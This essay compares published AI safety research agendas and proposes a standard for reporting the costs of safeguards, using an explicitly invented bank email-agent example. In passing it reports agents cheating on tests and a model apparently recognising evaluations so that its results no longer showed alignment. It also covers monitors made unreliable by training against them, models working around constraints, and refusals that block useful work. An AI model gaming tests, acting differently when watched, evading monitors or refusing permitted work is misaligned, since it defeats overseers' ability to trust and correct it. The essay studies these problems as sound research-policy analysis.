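A research agenda lists the questions an organisation wants researchers to work on, sometimes with funding attached. If it describes capability, verifiability and safety only as goals that support one another, researchers have little reason to look for cases where they conflict, or to measure those conflicts. Developers need such measurements to judge, for example, whether a safeguard is worth a tenfold rise in running costs.

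Four published agendas differ in how they handle these conflicts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *Our Research Agenda* sets out the priorities of UK AISI, which ran the cheating tests. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) guides applicants for research grants of up to $5 million per project from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists open problems that the company's researchers would like more people to work on.

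### The conflicts they name

The Singapore Consensus is the most direct about conflicts. It states that designing safe systems "will always require some tradeoffs with genuinely useful capabilities" and gives examples. Making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge also removes some of its beneficial uses. Using a monitor's output to train a system can make the monitor less reliable, a risk that Xiong and colleagues also noted.

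Another case is scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. The contributors warn that developers could use it to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably, even though it seems only to improve verifiability. They also warn that this kind of research can become safetywashing.

A busy official might miss these warnings, because the sentence about tradeoffs comes about 30 pages into the document. The opening pages, written partly for policymakers, stress that doubts about safety are holding back the use of AI, and call progress on agents' reliability and security "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". That may also be true, but someone who reads only those pages will learn much more about how the goals help each other than about how they conflict.

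Anthropic's researchers describe a conflict between capability and safety, though they don't call it one. They wrote that the main reason AI systems didn't pose catastrophic risks was that they lacked many of the capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe. If so, every gain in those capabilities removes some of the existing protection. Developers then need either good evidence that a model is aligned or safeguards that would hold even if it weren't. The researchers also expect oversight to become more expensive as tasks get harder, because it will need scarce experts or costly experiments.

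Schmidt Sciences presents possible conflicts as open questions. One is whether a model with a richer understanding of the world becomes more robust, or mainly gets better at finding ways around its constraints. Another is under what conditions training produces reasoning that supervisors can follow but that is "misaligned in spirit". This is a fair way to treat a suspected conflict, since researchers can report either answer as a finding.

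UK AISI mostly implies conflicts through its stated aims. It wants methods that remove a narrow harmful ability "without degrading other model capabilities", which suggests that existing methods sometimes degrade them. It states one conflict openly, which is that it can't publish all of its methods because some of its work is sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't fully check its work, and it accepts this loss of verifiability for the sake of security.

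### Who measures the cost, and who decides?

UK AISI asks most clearly for the costs of safeguards to be measured. It plans to test safeguards for agents in realistic settings, with "careful measurements of costs and user friction" (the extra effort a safeguard requires of users). It is also keen to see studies of real human reviewers, and may examine how their success depends on the time they spend on each record. Such studies could show the effects of fatigue and workload, which Muruaga's simulation left out because its reviewer was never tired or busy.

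Schmidt Sciences doesn't ask applicants to measure how much a safeguard reduces capability. It also excludes projects on model safeguards such as input and output filters, where this reduction is relatively easy to measure.

The Singapore Consensus lists what a report on an agent's evaluation should document, including the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the definition of success, and the assumptions that connect the agent's behaviour in the test to a real risk. This would make results easier to check, but a developer could supply everything on the list without revealing how many tasks a safeguard had prevented the agent from completing.

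It is less clear who should choose between two goals that conflict. The Singapore Consensus covers technical research and leaves policy to others. Its companion report on managing agents' risks does let deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, decide when to intervene, according to their own tolerance for risk. A bank would then choose how much fraud to tolerate, although its customers might bear some of the losses.

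Schmidt Sciences also leaves policy and governance out of its agenda. UK AISI passes its findings to governments and developers, but doesn't say what should happen if a developer disagrees with them. Anthropic considers a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory, and asks, "What could we do to feel comfortable widely deploying such a model?" That leaves the judgement to the developer, with no role for the people the model might harm.

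### What the organisations have to gain

Some contributors to the Singapore Consensus work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies that sell AI, while others come from universities, governments and charities. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, where researchers proposed the AI-45° Law, sat on the steering committee. All contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Agreement among people with such different interests is some evidence that tradeoffs exist. They found it harder to agree on which research should come first, and a document that needs wide agreement can't easily specify who should lose when goals conflict.

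UK AISI belongs to a government that hopes AI will "kickstart an era of economic growth", and it relies on cooperation from the companies whose models it tests. Its own work can also increase capability, because its staff build very strong agents to find out the most that agents can do. When they wrote the agenda, their agent had the best results on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The institute explains why it needs such agents, but not how it weighs that need against the chance that others will copy its techniques.

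Schmidt Sciences' grants create incentives even though it isn't selling a model. According to a notice for applicants, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, the support includes credits for using leading companies' models. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) makes funding for later years depend on progress towards the goals in a team's proposal. A team that promised a safeguard with no loss of capability therefore has a reason to play down any loss it finds. If it had promised to measure the loss instead, it could report a large one as progress.

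Anthropic sells AI models and wants research that "AI developers will find useful". Evidence that nobody should release a certain kind of model would be useful to the public, but much less welcome to a company that had just built one. Such interests suggest which results an agenda's authors might be slow to ask for, though they don't show that the agenda is dishonest.

### A reporting standard

Researchers could fill most of these gaps by reporting seven things:

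1. **What they mean by "together".** A team that claims technical dependence has to show that progress on one goal stalls without progress on another. A team that wants a matched pace has to say how much safety each level of capability requires. Joint measurement requires only the measurements.
2. **Results with and without the safeguard.** These should use the same model and the same tasks, because a newer model may hide the loss. The team should also say how large a loss its test could have missed. If an agent pays about 90% of bills correctly, and the team tests 100 bills with the safeguard and another 100 without it, chance alone could produce a difference of eight points. "No significant loss" may just mean that the test was small.
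3. **Several settings of the safeguard.** A household and a large company may want different settings, and neither can choose if the team publishes only its favourite. Picking the best of many settings also makes a lucky result look like a good design.
4. **Whether the safety score merely follows capability.** Ren and colleagues tested this across many models. For a single agent, the team can put in a stronger model without the safeguard and see how much safer the agent becomes anyway.
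5. **What kind of cost there is.** A safeguard may reduce accuracy, use more computing power, cause delays or take up people's time, and a team can often reduce one cost by increasing another. In Muruaga's tests, approvals recovered part of the lost capability, but someone who saw only the final success rate would think that the recovery was free.
6. **What would count as a conflict, and what the team would then give up.** The team should decide this in advance and name the person who will make the choice. It is easy to call a loss modest once the results are in.
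7. **Failures.** Suppose that a safeguard really costs 4 points of capability, and that chance moves each team's measurement by a standard deviation of 4 points. If teams publish only when they measure a loss of less than 1 point, about 23% of them will publish. Their average result will be a gain of 1.3 points.

The standard applies to work that changes an agent or makes a claim about one. A mathematician who proves a theorem about programs has no agent to test and should be able to say so in one sentence.

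### What existing practices already cover

Researchers and companies already do some of this. Vaid, for example, preregistered a study of how cheating spreads among agents. Researchers who publish a plan in advance can use it to state what would count as a conflict. The plan also helps to expose unpublished failures, because anyone can compare it with what the researchers later report.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI has sketched one for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company, to show that it won't leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims:

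- The testers, playing the role of attackers, drew out the agent's full ability to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The developers are cautious when they use the test results to predict the chance of a leak.

A bank could make the same argument about the email agent and forged invoices. If the testers had tried only clumsy forgeries, the first claim would fail, and everyone could see that the conclusion no longer followed. Schmidt Sciences would also like researchers to ask what evidence would show that a test is too unreliable to support such a case.

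But a safety case only has to show that a system is safe enough. The bank could complete one without mentioning that its safeguard leaves thousands of bills unpaid. To disclose that conflict, the bank would also need to report the results without the safeguard and list what it gave up by using it.

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and protections, and some include unwelcome results. The Singapore Consensus recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results weren't reliable evidence of alignment, and Anthropic published that conclusion. Anyone who relies on the other safety tests needs to know about this failure of evaluation.

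System cards can also show where a safeguard will take up people's time. According to OpenAI's card for Operator, its web-browsing agent, Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. To meet the standard, OpenAI would also have to report how often each of these happens in ordinary use and how many tasks go unfinished as a result.

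Developers may already have some of the data they need for a comparison, because evaluators sometimes test a version of a model that hasn't learned to refuse requests. Giving both versions the same ordinary tasks would also measure how much useful work the refusals prevent.

### Two ways to describe the same results

Suppose a bank's developers give their email agent a stronger model and add a check that holds some payments until the customer approves them. The figures below are invented.

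| Agent | Bills paid correctly and on time | Forged invoices paid | Payments an auditor can confirm | Approvals per 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model, no check | 86% | 15% | 55% | 0 |
| New model, no check | 94% | 12% | 60% | 0 |
| New model, holds payments over £200 to new payees | 93% | 7% | 62% | 4 |
| New model, holds all payments to new payees | 90% | 2% | 66% | 15 |
| New model, holds every payment | 81% | 3% | 98% | 100 |

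The developers choose to hold all payments to new payees. Their next research agenda could include this paragraph:

> Capability, verifiability and safety advance together in our approach. Since last year, the share of bills our email agent pays correctly and on time has risen from 86% to 90%. It now pays 2% of forged invoices, down from 15%, and auditors can confirm more of its payments. We will continue to pursue all three goals in parallel.

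All the figures match the table, but the paragraph compares two different models. The new model raised the share of bills paid correctly and on time by 8 points, and the check then lowered it by 4. Of the 13-point fall in forgeries paid, 3 points came from the new model and 10 from the check. The paragraph also leaves out the approvals, which are most of what a customer would notice.

A paragraph that followed the standard might read:

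We claim only that researchers should measure the three goals together. With the same model, holding payments to new payees for customer approval cut the share of forged invoices paid from 12% to 2%. It also cut the share of bills paid correctly and on time from 94% to 90%, and customers had to approve 15 of every 100 payments. Before the test, the bank's fraud committee decided that a loss of more than 2 points would count as a conflict, and that it would accept a loss of up to 5 points to bring forgeries below 3%. The 4-point loss was therefore a conflict, and the committee has accepted it. Holding every payment made far more of them auditable, but customers stopped reading the requests and approved more forgeries, so we gave up the gain in auditability. We have published results for every setting, and for an email filter that we abandoned because it deleted genuine bills. We next aim to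 recover the 4 points without letting more forgeries through.

The last row of the table shows a conflict that a comparison of only two goals would miss. Holding every payment is best for verifiability, but worse for capability and safety than holding only payments to new payees. The likely cause is what the Singapore Consensus calls approval fatigue.

The second paragraph and the table also help other banks decide what to do. Suppose a bank handles a million bills a month, receives another 1,000 forged invoices, and expects each approval to take a customer one minute. The following table shows what each step would achieve:

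| Change | Frauds prevented per month | Customers' time per fraud prevented | Bills no longer paid correctly and on time, per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no check to holding payments over £200 to new payees | 50 | 13 hours | 200 |
| From there to holding all payments to new payees | 50 | 37 hours | 600 |

Each step prevents the same number of frauds, but the second costs about three times as much per fraud prevented. If most forged invoices are for small amounts, the bank might reasonably stop after the first step. The bank couldn't work this out from the 2% figure alone, or from a report that covered only the developers' chosen setting.

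### Would it help competitors?

A company worried about helping its rivals could still report most of what the standard covers, because most of it is results. A rival can't copy a payment check just from learning that it lowers an agent's score by 4 points. Reporting failures helps rivals more, because they can avoid repeating them, but for safety work that is partly the purpose. The Singapore Consensus points out that competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information because accidents hurt the whole industry. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

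The greater danger is that the first company to report a loss will look worse than companies that say nothing. A rival could advertise that its agent pays 94% of bills and not mention forgeries.

Suspicious buyers would weaken this incentive. Suppose five companies sell email agents whose safeguards lower performance by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, and buyers assume that any company that doesn't publish its drop has the average drop of all the companies that don't. At first that average is 5, so the companies with drops of 1 and 3 gain by publishing. The average among the others then rises to 7, so the company with a drop of 5 publishes. That leaves an average of 8, so the company with a drop of 7 publishes too.

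This works only if buyers notice when a company doesn't publish its figures and can trust the figures that are published. Ordinary customers may do neither. A large bank could refuse to buy an agent without the figures, and a regulator could require them from every company at once.

Attackers are a more serious problem than competitors. If the developers publish the forgeries that fooled their agent, thieves will use them. The bank can publish the overall rate and show the examples only to outside reviewers, as some AI companies have promised to do with their safety practices. The Singapore Consensus describes a more secure arrangement in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. The public still has to trust the reviewers, so protecting the bank's customers this way makes the results somewhat harder to verify.

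### Would it become a formality?

Companies could also follow the standard without learning anything from it. A team might set its threshold for a conflict at a loss of 50 points, report three nearly identical settings, and publish one harmless failure. Even accurate reports may change nothing. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives weren't enough.

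Some parts of the standard are harder to satisfy with empty answers. Anyone can compare a loss with a threshold the team published earlier. An outside reviewer can choose one of the settings or rerun a random sample of the tests. Before the test, the reviewer can also ask which results would lead the bank to reject the safeguard or restrict the agent. If no plausible result would do so, the threshold isn't serious.

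The report also has to affect a decision. The bank could bar the agent from paying new payees until the developers supply the figures, then set the payment limit according to the results. A funder could pay the next year's grant to any team that ran its registered test properly and published the result, even if the safeguard failed.
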